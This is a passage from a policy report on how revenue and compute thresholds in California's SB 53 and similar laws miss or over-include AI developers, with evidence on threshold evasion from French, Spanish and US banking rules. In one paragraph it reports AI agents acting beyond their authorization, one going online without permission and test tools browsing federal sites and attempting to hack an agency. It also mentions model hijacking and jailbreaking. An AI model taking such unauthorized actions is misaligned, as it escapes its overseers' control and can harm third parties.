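| OpenAI | Yes | 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5; later models reportedly above 10^26 | Large |
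| xAI | Yes, with affiliates | 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 | Large |
| Google | Yes | 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra; unknown for newer models | Almost certainly large |
| Meta | Yes | 5.2 × 10^25 for Llama 4 Behemoth (preliminary); unknown for newer models | Probably large |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Unknown | Not large; possibly a frontier developer |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
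| DeepSeek | Unknown; depends partly on a hedge fund | Below 10^26 in October 2025; unknown since | Outside the act in October 2025; unknown since |
| Mistral | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2; unknown for newer models | Outside the act on that estimate |
| Alibaba | Yes | 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen-2.5 72B; unknown for newer models | Large if any model exceeds 10^26 |

Any revenue threshold up to about $4.5 billion would give the same result for the first five companies. The doubt about Google and Meta concerns compute. Both have released new models since Epoch AI's list ended, including Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, which the newsletter writer Zvi covered in *AI #190* in October 2026. Given their budgets, it would be surprising if neither company had crossed 10^26 by now.

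### Laboratories with investors but few sales

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a well-funded developer that a revenue threshold can miss. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue or product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which said the money would let it increase its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

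Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites an estimate by The Economist that SSI has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. The $8 billion would pay for 57 training runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each, ignoring all other expenses. But SSI cannot be a large frontier developer in 2026, because it had no sales in 2025. Even if a court counted interest as revenue, $8 billion at 4 percent would earn only $320 million a year, still below the threshold.

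Nvidia's revenue would put SSI far over the threshold if Nvidia controlled it. SB 53 doesn't define control, but a minority stake normally isn't enough. If Nvidia's $5 billion bought new shares at the earlier $32 billion valuation, Nvidia would own about 14 percent of SSI. Zvi also reported that Nvidia planned to buy all of Reflection, another AI developer, which would give it control. If that deal closes and Reflection trains a frontier model, Nvidia's sales will count toward Reflection's total, however little Reflection earns.

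It is not known whether SSI has crossed the compute threshold. If its largest run so far took more than 10^25 operations, a run of the same length on ten times the capacity would exceed 10^26. In August 2026 one of its investors said a first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Even if SSI began selling a model that September, it would have to earn more than $500 million in four months to count as a large developer in 2027. Otherwise the earliest it could count as one would be January 2028.

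Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, is a less certain case. It has raised $2 billion and probably has some revenue, because it sells Tinker, which customers use to fine-tune AI models. But too little is public about its sales or the compute used to train its own models to apply the tests.

These two companies belong to a larger group journalists call neolabs, research laboratories that put long-term breakthroughs ahead of quick sales. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had none. The 29 raised an average of about $790 million, enough for five training runs at $140 million each. A typical neolab can afford less than that, since a few have raised several billion dollars each. Some may never train a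 large general-purpose model, but any that did would probably have revenue well below the threshold.

The revenue threshold, not the compute threshold, misses low-revenue laboratories that train large models. Once such a laboratory begins a large enough training run, it still has the basic duties in California's SB 53, including transparency and incident reporting. Summaries of the law often overlook this. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), for example, does not describe California's law or New York's as applying to small developers, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies the basic duties to every frontier developer.

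### Models that never leave the laboratory

A revenue threshold works worst when a laboratory trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. A laboratory with no product has no revenue, however capable its model is. Merger regulators faced a milder version of this problem when Facebook bought WhatsApp, which had hundreds of millions of users but little revenue.

Suppose a laboratory with $8 billion from investors trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses it internally to write code and design the next model. The laboratory does not have to produce a transparency report, because the requirement applies only once a developer "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing the model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment either.

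SB 53's rules on internal use apply only to large developers. They must send risk summaries to the state and have frameworks that cover a review before extensive internal use and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A laboratory with no revenue has none of these duties, even if it uses its models only internally.

The state would learn little from the remaining duties. The laboratory needn't report a theft or loss of control that injures nobody. It must report some kinds of deception by its model, but the act doesn't require it to look for them. The ban on misleading statements has no effect on a company that makes no statements. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a laboratory that gave nobody this responsibility might have no protected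 employees.

Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that a company can lose control of AI agents without selling access to them. Besides the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent went online without authorization on 20 September, according to Gulf News, which also reports that tools under test had browsed US federal websites without permission and tried to hack one agency. OpenAI's revenue puts it under SB 53's rules on internal use. A laboratory with the same agents but no sales would fall outside those rules, and might not have to report similar incidents if nobody was hurt.

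A developer without customers avoids some dangers, because outsiders cannot ask its model for help with a weapon and no hospital or bank depends on it. But the model could still be stolen, or the developer could lose control of it. If the developer is using the model to speed up its own research, the model's abilities could also grow considerably before anyone outside sees them.

Telling a regulator more would probably add only a modest burden, because investors already ask for similar information. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia obtained "rare access" to SSI's secret research before investing. A confidential summary for the state would need much less detail. A law could also apply the internal-use rules to every frontier developer and keep the revenue test for its other duties, which would give the state a few more reports from the companies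 it knows least about.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. The fund would therefore be an affiliate under SB 53, so its revenue would count toward DeepSeek's.

Counting an owner's revenue toward the threshold can make an AI developer's legal status depend on financial markets. Suppose a fund manager looks after $10 billion for clients and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains. The manager earns $100 million in a year with no gains and $600 million in a year when the fund rises by 25 percent. After the second year, a frontier developer the manager owned would be classed as large from the following January, with no change to the developer's models.

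Abolishing the revenue test, however, would not have brought DeepSeek itself under the law, because Singer and Phillips-Robins found that its latest models in October 2025 fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. They also cite tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking (tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions) and jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards).

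A developer below SB 53's compute threshold has no duties under the act, whereas one below only the revenue threshold still has the basic ones. The act only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below 10^26 operations. The EU's compute threshold is lower, so it covers some models that California's does not. Mistral Large 2, from France's Mistral, used about a fifth of the compute in California's threshold but twice the amount in the EU's, on Epoch AI's low-precision estimate. GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is also above the EU threshold, at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25. The EU would presume that either model posed systemic risk if its developer offered it there. DeepSeek-V2, at 10^24, would be below both thresholds.

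If these developers do cross 10^26, revenue will affect their duties. Alibaba has far more than $500 million in sales and would immediately count as a large developer. Zvi's *AI #195* lists its Qwen4 Max among the new models of November 2026 but gives no figure for its training compute. A smaller company could train an equally powerful model and have only the basic duties. Publishing the weights would require a transparency report, since SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment.

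Foreign developers also raise a question of jurisdiction. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart. A Chinese model that a New York company downloaded and ran might meet that condition, but the state would still struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets in the United States.

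### How long a miss matters

Missing a developer matters less if its models are well behind the best ones. Companies at the frontier then reach dangerous abilities first, and their risk assessments give governments and other companies time to prepare. That time is roughly equal to the lag between the leaders and open-weight developers.

A developer that stays below 10^26 operations could match Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, once training methods are about 4.6 times as efficient. At the threefold and sixfold yearly efficiency gains assumed earlier, that takes about 17 and 10 months respectively. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, so on these assumptions another developer could first have matched it without becoming a frontier developer roughly between December 2025 and July 2026.

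An older comparison gives a similar figure. OpenAI released GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, in March 2023. Sixteen months later, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model on Epoch AI's list with a higher estimate. This is the lag in training compute, which can differ considerably from the lag in ability. A developer can catch up in ability faster by training on the leading models' answers, or fall further behind if the leaders keep their best methods secret.

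Ten months is short compared with the time it takes to change a law. If a leading model showed a new dangerous ability in March, an open-weight model outside the act could have the same ability by the following January. California's Department of Technology is required to recommend changes to the definitions only once a year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would still have to pass a bill. A lag of 17 months would leave time for one legislative session.

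Open weights also make the effects of even a brief gap in coverage permanent. A developer that only sells access to its model can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, but one that releases the weights can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A warning of 10 to 17 months is therefore useful mainly for measures that don't depend on the developer, such as fixing vulnerable software. With a pre-revenue laboratory there may be no warning, because it could be ahead of the companies with the heavier duties.

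### Large companies outside the AI industry

The revenue test can also impose heavy duties on companies that do little AI work. *More on SB 53* cites an industry count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Because the threshold covers revenue from every line of business, each already meets the revenue half of the definition of a large frontier developer.

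The compute test excludes nearly all high-revenue companies outside the AI industry. A bank has little reason to pay for such a large training run when it can rent access to a better model for much less. The model must also be a foundation model. If a bank used 10^26 operations to train a model only to spot fraudulent card payments, the act wouldn't apply, because such a model isn't general in its output or adaptable to many different tasks.

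Saudi Aramco, the oil producer, came closest to California's compute threshold of any company from another industry on Epoch AI's list. Training its Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. If Aramco trained a model with nine or ten times as much compute and California had jurisdiction over the company, its oil revenue would immediately make it a large frontier developer.

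Licensing a model doesn't have the same effect, because a company that buys access to Claude or GPT-6 hasn't trained anything. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own computers hasn't either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws regulate only model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson expects most large companies to license models and customise them. He predicts that if they do, California will try to regulate them too.

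Whether full duties are excessive for a bank depends on how capable its model is. A bank that trained one of the world's most capable models would create much the same risks of theft and loss of control as an AI company, so the law would have good reason to cover it. A better example of over-inclusion is a bank whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations but is years behind the leading models. That bank would need a framework and regular risk summaries, while a start-up with a much more capable model and $400 million in revenue would not.

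The cost to the bank would be small. Chilson worries that the duties will discourage companies outside the AI industry from building their own models, but the cost of the training run deters them much more.

The revenue threshold will catch more companies needlessly if computing prices keep falling. If one in a hundred of the 9,100 companies eventually trained a frontier model, there would be 91 more large frontier developers. Each would send California a summary every three months, for a total of 364 a year, many of them about models with little power to cause a catastrophe. A test of AI revenue or AI spending would exclude most of these companies, and so would a higher compute threshold.

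### Companies that fine-tune another developer's model

SB 53 does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model counts as a "frontier developer". The definition of that term refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own computing power counts. But the definition of "frontier model" counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification, which suggests that the original developer's computing power counts too.

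Suppose a bank with $50 billion in revenue downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with another 10^22. At the chip speed and price used earlier for newer hardware, the fine-tuning would cost about $11,000. If only the bank's own computing counts, the total is one ten-thousandth of the threshold and the bank has no duties. If the original run counts too, the bank becomes a large frontier developer, with all the duties of one.

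Chilson takes the first view and concludes that the act places no obligations on companies that fine-tune other firms' models. A commenter on his post asks why the original run wouldn't count, since the definition of a frontier model expressly includes it. Chilson's reading seems stronger, because otherwise the words about what the person has used would add very little. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, a news report on an earlier draft, is consistent with his reading. It described the bill as designed not to burden start-ups and researchers that fine-tune leading developers' models. But a report about a draft is weak evidence of what the final text means.

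Under the narrower reading, some models above 10^26 operations would have no frontier developer. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish it, and an unrelated company could add 2 × 10^25. The resulting model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would have used more than 10^26. The broader reading would cover the second company, along with every business that makes a minor adjustment to a frontier model.

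With a service such as Tinker, the customer supplies the data and decides how to fine-tune the model, while Thinking Machines Lab's system carries out the training. Under the broader reading, the act also doesn't specify whether the customer or the company has "trained" the result.

SB 53 also leaves unclear who must report on a modified model. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and Chilson worries that the original developer could be responsible for changes made by strangers. The text seems to place the duty on the frontier developer that deploys the new version, which would normally exclude the original developer. If the company that modified the model isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a report. Legislators could settle most of these cases by counting the original run only when the modifying company's own computing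 exceeds a minimum, such as 10^25 operations. That would exclude the bank but include the company that added 2 × 10^25.

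## How companies avoid thresholds and how laws respond

Some developers fall below a revenue threshold because they are young or because of how a law defines its terms. Others could arrange to stay below it. The table lists four ways of doing so, using the states' $500 million threshold.

| Response | Example | What actually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | A developer earns $520 million and claims $490 million | Only the reported figure |
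| Shifting | A developer moves $25 million of sales from December to January, or into another company | The year, or the company that receives the money |
| Holding back growth | A developer turns customers away once its revenue reaches $495 million | The amount of business it does |
| Moving the regulated activity | A company with high revenue pays an independent firm to train its model | Which company does the training |

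Legislators should care whether companies avoid a threshold by misreporting revenue, turning customers away, or moving training elsewhere. Better checks on revenue figures can stop misreporting, and a company that misreports still serves its customers. If companies turn customers away, the threshold itself causes economic damage that stricter checks would not fix. If the training moves elsewhere, it is just as dangerous, but the developer doing it has lighter duties.

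### How economists detect avoidance

The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size rises, so a cluster of firms just below a legal threshold, with a gap just above it, suggests that some are adjusting to stay under. Economists call this pattern bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the data on firms well away from the threshold and estimate from it how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule.

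Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms with revenue between €5.9 million and the €6 million threshold, but there are actually 130. At the predicted density of one firm per €1,000 of revenue, the 30 extra firms would fill a band €30,000 wide. The cluster is therefore as large as if every firm that belonged within €30,000 above the threshold had moved below it.

Bunching below a threshold can't show how firms stayed under it. A firm with €6.1 million in sales that reports €5.9 million looks the same in the data as one that turned away €200,000 in orders. Some avoidance produces no cluster. A business that splits into two companies with €3.5 million each is no longer near the threshold, and outsourcing a regulated activity may not change a company's size. A cluster could also be a response to another rule that starts at the same size.

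### France's 50-employee rules

*More on SB 53* cites France's 50-employee threshold as an example of how a cut-off can distort growth. A French firm that reaches it must set up a works council (a body of elected employees that management has to consult), create a health and safety committee and adopt a profit-sharing plan, among other duties.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 for about 2.2 million French firms a year. Its main estimates cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms were also more likely to stay at 49 employees two years running (12 percent) than at 47 (4 percent) or 52 (2 percent).

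To estimate what the rules cost, the study relies on a regularity called a power law. The number of French firms of a given size is roughly proportional to that size raised to the power −1.8, so doubling the size cuts the number by a factor of about 3.5. Rules that make every worker more expensive shrink the firms above the threshold, which lowers the whole upper part of the curve. In the model, if the rules multiply the cost of labor by τ, they multiply the number of firms at each size beyond the gap by

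τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where β is the exponent of 1.8 and θ describes how quickly output rises as a firm adds workers. With θ set at 0.8, the drop in the data implies that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The formula then gives 1.023^−4, or about 0.91, which means about 9 percent fewer firms at each size.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. The tax figure depends heavily on θ, which they took from earlier research. Setting θ to 0.5 would raise the tax figure to 5.9 percent, and setting it to 0.9 would lower the figure to 0.7 percent.

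The researchers doubted that firms were simply lying about their size. They argued that workers are hard to hide because they have contracts and pension rights. Investment per worker also rises just below the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Stand-alone firms bunched below the threshold too, so splitting into subsidiaries could not explain the whole pattern. It may explain some of it, because the drop at 50 workers was smaller when the researchers added together the firms in each corporate group.

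Later research points mostly to misreporting. Employers report the head count in the tax records themselves. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated it, using the same definition of size, from the payroll records that employers must file for each worker's social security. Those records are much harder to manipulate, and the cluster at 49 employees disappeared when they were used.

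In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compare each firm's declared headcount with its payroll records for 2002 to 2015. Careless counting was common, and at most sizes about half of firms declared fewer workers than the payroll records showed. But at 50 actual employees, the share jumped to about 70 percent. Under-reporting by exactly one worker became more common at 50 employees, by two workers at 51, and so on. This pattern comes from firms declaring exactly 49 employees, and random mistakes wouldn't produce it.

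Firms could safely misreport their head count on tax returns because it doesn't affect the tax, and a wrong number brings no tax penalty. The labor code uses a different count, based on full-time equivalents over many months, which unions and workers have no way to calculate. The declared number is often the only one they can look up, so in practice whether anyone asks for a works council depends on it. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 percent as declared size passed 49, but it hardly changed as actual size passed 50.

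Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms that actually had 50 to 55 employees. Those that claimed to have fewer than 50 later grew about as fast as those that told the truth. French firms therefore seem to have responded largely by underreporting their headcount, with little sign that they held back real growth.

The dispute isn't completely settled. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, which showed a weaker drop at 50 and gave similar cost estimates. But under-reporting could account for some of their other evidence. If a firm with 52 workers declares 49, its investment per worker appears 6 percent higher than it is, even if the firm has bought no extra machines.

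### Spain's €6 million revenue threshold

A Spanish tax threshold is a closer match for the AI laws because it is also based on revenue. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Firms above and below the threshold face the same tax rates, but the unit has more auditors per firm.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts that Spanish firms must file by law. Their data cover 1995 to 2007, when the threshold stayed at €6 million, and include more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. Firms clustered just below the threshold. On average, they cut their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6 percent. That average is low because many firms did not react. Those that did cut reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or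 4.6 to 8.7 percent.

To find out whether these firms had really sold less, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at how much the firms spent on materials and wages. Their model predicts that if firms were holding back sales, both would be a larger share of revenue just above the threshold than just below it. The wage share did rise at the threshold, but the materials share fell sharply.

Hidden sales would explain the fall in the materials share. Suppose a firm sells €6.2 million of goods and spends €3.1 million on materials, or 50 percent of its revenue. If it reports sales of only €5.9 million, materials appear to take up 52.5 percent. Firms below the threshold may also have exaggerated their spending on materials to reduce their taxable profit, and understated wages to save payroll tax. The ratios don't prove what caused the cluster, as the study acknowledges, but they rule out the possibility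 that firms stayed below the threshold only by selling less. At least part of the missing revenue was earned but not reported.

In the journal version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also report that the response was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Manufacturers and wholesalers, which sell mostly to other businesses, bunched below the threshold more than shops and restaurants did. An auditor can compare a wholesaler's sales with its customers' records, so a dishonest wholesaler has more to lose from crossing the threshold and being monitored more closely.

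### Thresholds that depend on a single day

How easily companies can avoid a threshold also depends on what the law measures. Some American disclosure and auditing rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, measured on one day in the middle of the company's financial year. If a rule applies from $75 million, directors of a company with a $76 million float can reduce the float to $74 million by buying $2 million of shares from outside investors before that day.

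Banks can also avoid a threshold by temporarily reducing their assets. A federal limit on debit-card fees exempts banks that, together with their affiliates, had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of the previous calendar year. A bank with $10.1 billion could sell $200 million of loans in late December and buy similar ones in January. It would have reported its assets truthfully and lost little business.

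Revenue is harder to shift in this way because it builds up over twelve months. A developer that has earned $600 million by December can't undo those sales.

### What carries over to AI developers

There are too few frontier AI developers for a bunching study. Epoch AI estimates that only twelve developers are above even the EU's lower compute threshold, which is not enough to fit a smooth curve. Regulators would have to examine each company near the threshold individually.

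Holding back growth to stay below a $500 million threshold makes little sense for a fast-growing developer. One that earns $490 million this year and expects to triple that next year would have to give up about $970 million in sales to save perhaps $5 million in compliance costs, the illustrative figure used earlier. It would also lose customers to competitors and alarm its investors. Holding back could save money for a mature business that expects revenue to grow by 2 percent from $495 million. It would give up about $5 million in sales, which is only $1 million in profit at a 20 percent margin. Few companies that train frontier models grow that slowly.

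Misreporting is also unattractive for a developer that needs to show investors high sales. But the French evidence shows that misreporting becomes easy when a law relies on a number that nobody checks and there is no penalty for getting it wrong. The state laws leave developers to work out their own status, and none appears to require a developer below $500 million to file its revenue figure. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the French authorities should enforce the labor rules using reliable data they already hold. An American state could likewise ask a developer near the threshold for its audited accounts or its income tax return.

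Shifting sales between years would be cheaper. A developer on course for $510 million in revenue could postpone $15 million of work from December to January and finish the year with $495 million. Under the states' calendar-year rule, it would stay out of the large category for all of the next year, even if its revenue reached $5 billion. A trailing twelve-month test would remove most of the benefit, because the postponed sales would enter the total a month later.

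A developer's main motive for staying below a threshold may be to avoid scrutiny rather than the cost of compliance. Askenazy and colleagues point out that the French rules as a whole let employees or public authorities become more involved in running a firm, and that some managers may resist this even if the rules cost the company nothing overall. An AI developer might similarly want to keep its safety framework or the risks of its internal models private. Illinois's yearly audit, which gives an outsider access to unredacted documents, could be a stronger reason to stay small than anything in California's law.

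A developer that wants to avoid a revenue threshold would probably do better to rearrange its business than to shrink it. For example, it could have an unaffiliated firm do the training. Suppose a software company with $8 billion in revenue pays an independent laboratory with no other income $400 million to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer.

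It is unclear whether the software company also counts as a developer. California's act covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a foundation model, and a company that orders and pays for a training run has arguably initiated it. But on the narrower reading of the act, only a person's own computing counts, and the company could argue that the laboratory used the computers. A legislature could settle the question by stating that a company that commissions a model counts as having trained it.

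Developers may also try to avoid compute thresholds by choosing how they count training operations or by keeping a model just under the limit.

### Legal tests for connected companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that developers could escape regulation by rearranging their corporate structure, for example by dividing research spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. They reply that such schemes are not new to the law, and they name four techniques for dealing with them.

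Banking regulators use common-control tests. Under federal law, a company controls a bank if it holds 25 percent of a class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake has control if the company has a controlling influence over management.

Labor law uses the integrated enterprise test to decide whether separate companies count as a single employer. The test considers whether they have interrelated operations, common management and ownership, and central control of labor relations. The 1965 Supreme Court case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite is the nearest precedent for a revenue threshold. It concerned whether jointly run radio stations could be treated as one business, in which case their combined receipts would meet the minimum for the federal labor board to take a case.

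Veil piercing allows a court to ignore the legal separation between a company and its owner, usually to make the owner pay the company's debts. Courts do this reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, for example, the owner of a New York taxi business had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued him personally. In 1966 the state's highest court held that the facts alleged were not enough to make him liable.

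The last technique, substantive consolidation, lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. In the case Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, which concerned the manufacturer Owens Corning, the appeals court refused to allow it.

The state laws already add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so none of these techniques is needed to stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by simply splitting into affiliated companies. The techniques would matter only if the companies had different owners, and they are least certain to work in that case.

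Ball and Ramakrishnan add that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious. With so few companies, a regulator could read the important contracts itself, if it had the power to demand them. But an arrangement the regulator notices can still be lawful. If two companies really are independent, a court may have to accept the arrangement until the legislature changes the law.

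### A research company that licenses its model

Suppose a research company raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells nothing to the public but licenses the model exclusively to a sales company with different owners, which earns $900 million a year from it. Under California's act, the research company is a frontier developer but doesn't have enough revenue to count as a large one. The act doesn't apply to the sales company, despite its revenue, because it hasn't trained a model.

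The research company would have only the basic duties. These would include a transparency report, because licensing a model to an outsider counts as deploying it. If a single parent owned both companies, the $900 million would count toward the revenue threshold, and the research company would be a large frontier developer.

If the two companies had separate owners, the research company would normally charge for the license, and the royalties would count as its revenue. If the sales company paid 60 percent of its $900 million in sales, the research company would receive $540 million and cross the threshold. At 50 percent, it would receive $450 million and stay below the threshold until the sales company's sales passed $1 billion. If sales triple every year, that delay is short, so an ordinary license is a weak way to avoid the law.

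The scheme works better if the owners can take their profit through another company. If ten investors each hold 10 percent of both companies, they lose nothing when the research company charges no royalty, because the profit reaches them through the sales company. They can then invest part of it in the research company, and that investment isn't revenue. Since no investor controls either company alone, the two companies may not have a shared controller that would make them affiliates.

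The table applies each legal test to this version of the scheme.

| Test | Would it connect the two companies? |
|---|---|
| Affiliate rule in the state laws | Doubtful, unless the investors act together or one company controls the other |
| Common control, as in banking | Possibly, if shared directors or the license terms give one company a controlling influence over the other |
| Integrated enterprise | Possibly, since the operations depend on each other and the owners are the same, but management and hiring may be separate |
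| Veil piercing | Unlikely if each company has its own money, staff and accounts |
| Substantive consolidation | No, unless the companies are bankrupt |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore convincing when the same people run both companies and the separation exists only on paper. It is less convincing when the companies have separate management and widely held shares. The banking and labor tests look the most useful, but a court wouldn't automatically apply them to an AI statute that doesn't mention them. A legislature could write a similar test into the statute's definition of control. It could also count the revenue that anyone earns by selling access to a developer's model, but the developer would then need sales figures from other companies.

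The paper's sample trigger, which is based on research spending, is harder to avoid this way. The research company can give away its sales, but it still has to pay for its training runs. To get below a spending threshold, it would have to divide the research among independent companies. That would be much harder than handing over sales, because a large training run needs one team to coordinate thousands of chips.

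No AI developer is publicly known to have separated research from sales, or moved its training to another firm, to stay below a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe evasion as something developers might attempt and give no example from the industry. Safe Superintelligence had no sales in 2025, but its founders started it a year before SB 53 had a revenue test. A license arranged to avoid the law might not become public quickly, since private companies don't usually publish their contracts.

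## How size thresholds work in banking, merger and platform law

The states' revenue thresholds are too new for anyone to know how they work in practice, but other fields have used size thresholds for much longer. Bank regulators measure a company's assets, merger authorities look at revenue or the price of a deal, and the European Union counts a platform's users.

### The $50 billion threshold for banks

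After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), which required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to any bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These rules, known as enhanced prudential standards, include tighter management of cash, stress tests that estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and plans for closing the bank in an orderly way. Congress wanted to protect the wider economy from the failure of a large bank.

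Regional banks objected that the rules treated them like the largest banks. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. SB 53's revenue threshold also rose fivefold during the summer of 2025. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, the act let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the standards, and from 2019 the Federal Reserve applied them in a lighter form. It had already raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion.

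Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers, mainly technology companies and their investors, had plenty of cash. Federal insurance didn't cover most of their deposits. SVB put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Depositors took out more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

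The table shows how the thresholds affected SVB's supervision.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises its threshold for intensive supervision, delaying it for SVB by at least three years |
| February 2021 | SVB moves to the group that supervises large banks, and its team grows from about 8 people to 20 |
| June 2021 | SVB's average assets pass $100 billion |
| July 2022 | The first enhanced standards apply, and SVB repeatedly fails its own test of whether it has enough cash |
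| March 2023 | SVB fails |
| 2024 | SVB's first stress test by the Federal Reserve would have taken place |

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later. It blamed SVB's managers. It also blamed its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and for not making SVB fix the ones they found. Its last main finding was that the lighter rules and a less assertive approach to supervision in the same years had made supervision less effective.

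Some of that effect came from how supervisors treated a bank below the threshold. According to the Federal Reserve, the hours it scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly. Supervisors measured its funding with a ratio that suited ordinary banks but made SVB's large, uninsured deposits look stable. The good ratings from this period then influenced the new supervisory team. In November 2021 the team found basic problems with how SVB managed its cash, but questioned whether it could reasonably change a rating only four months old.

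The review also estimated what the old rules would have required. They included a liquidity coverage ratio, which makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. SVB would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. But the estimate depends on more than the $50 billion threshold. The full ratio applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, so SVB could have come under it only through its foreign business. According to a note in the review, SVB might have managed its size and foreign exposure to avoid the rule, as firms near other thresholds do.

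Even full compliance might not have saved SVB. The withdrawals on 9 March and those expected the next day came to about 85 percent of its deposits, far more than a reserve for a month of stress could cover. *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) quotes the review's acknowledgement that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure", though they would probably have made SVB more resilient. A better argument for the old threshold is that it would have forced SVB to correct its problems sooner. But when SVB failed its own cash test in 2022, managers switched to less cautious assumptions, and they might have done the same under the earlier rules.

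Others dispute how much the lighter rules mattered. In *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the law firm Davis Polk compares the review with a later one by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The firm argues that the inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff and did not blame the lighter rules for reduced supervision, except while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. It also describes the first review as a self-assessment that staff prepared under extreme time pressure. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's top regulatory official in 2025, commissioned another review from the Starling Advisory Group. According to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, that review found that examiners had been slow to act.

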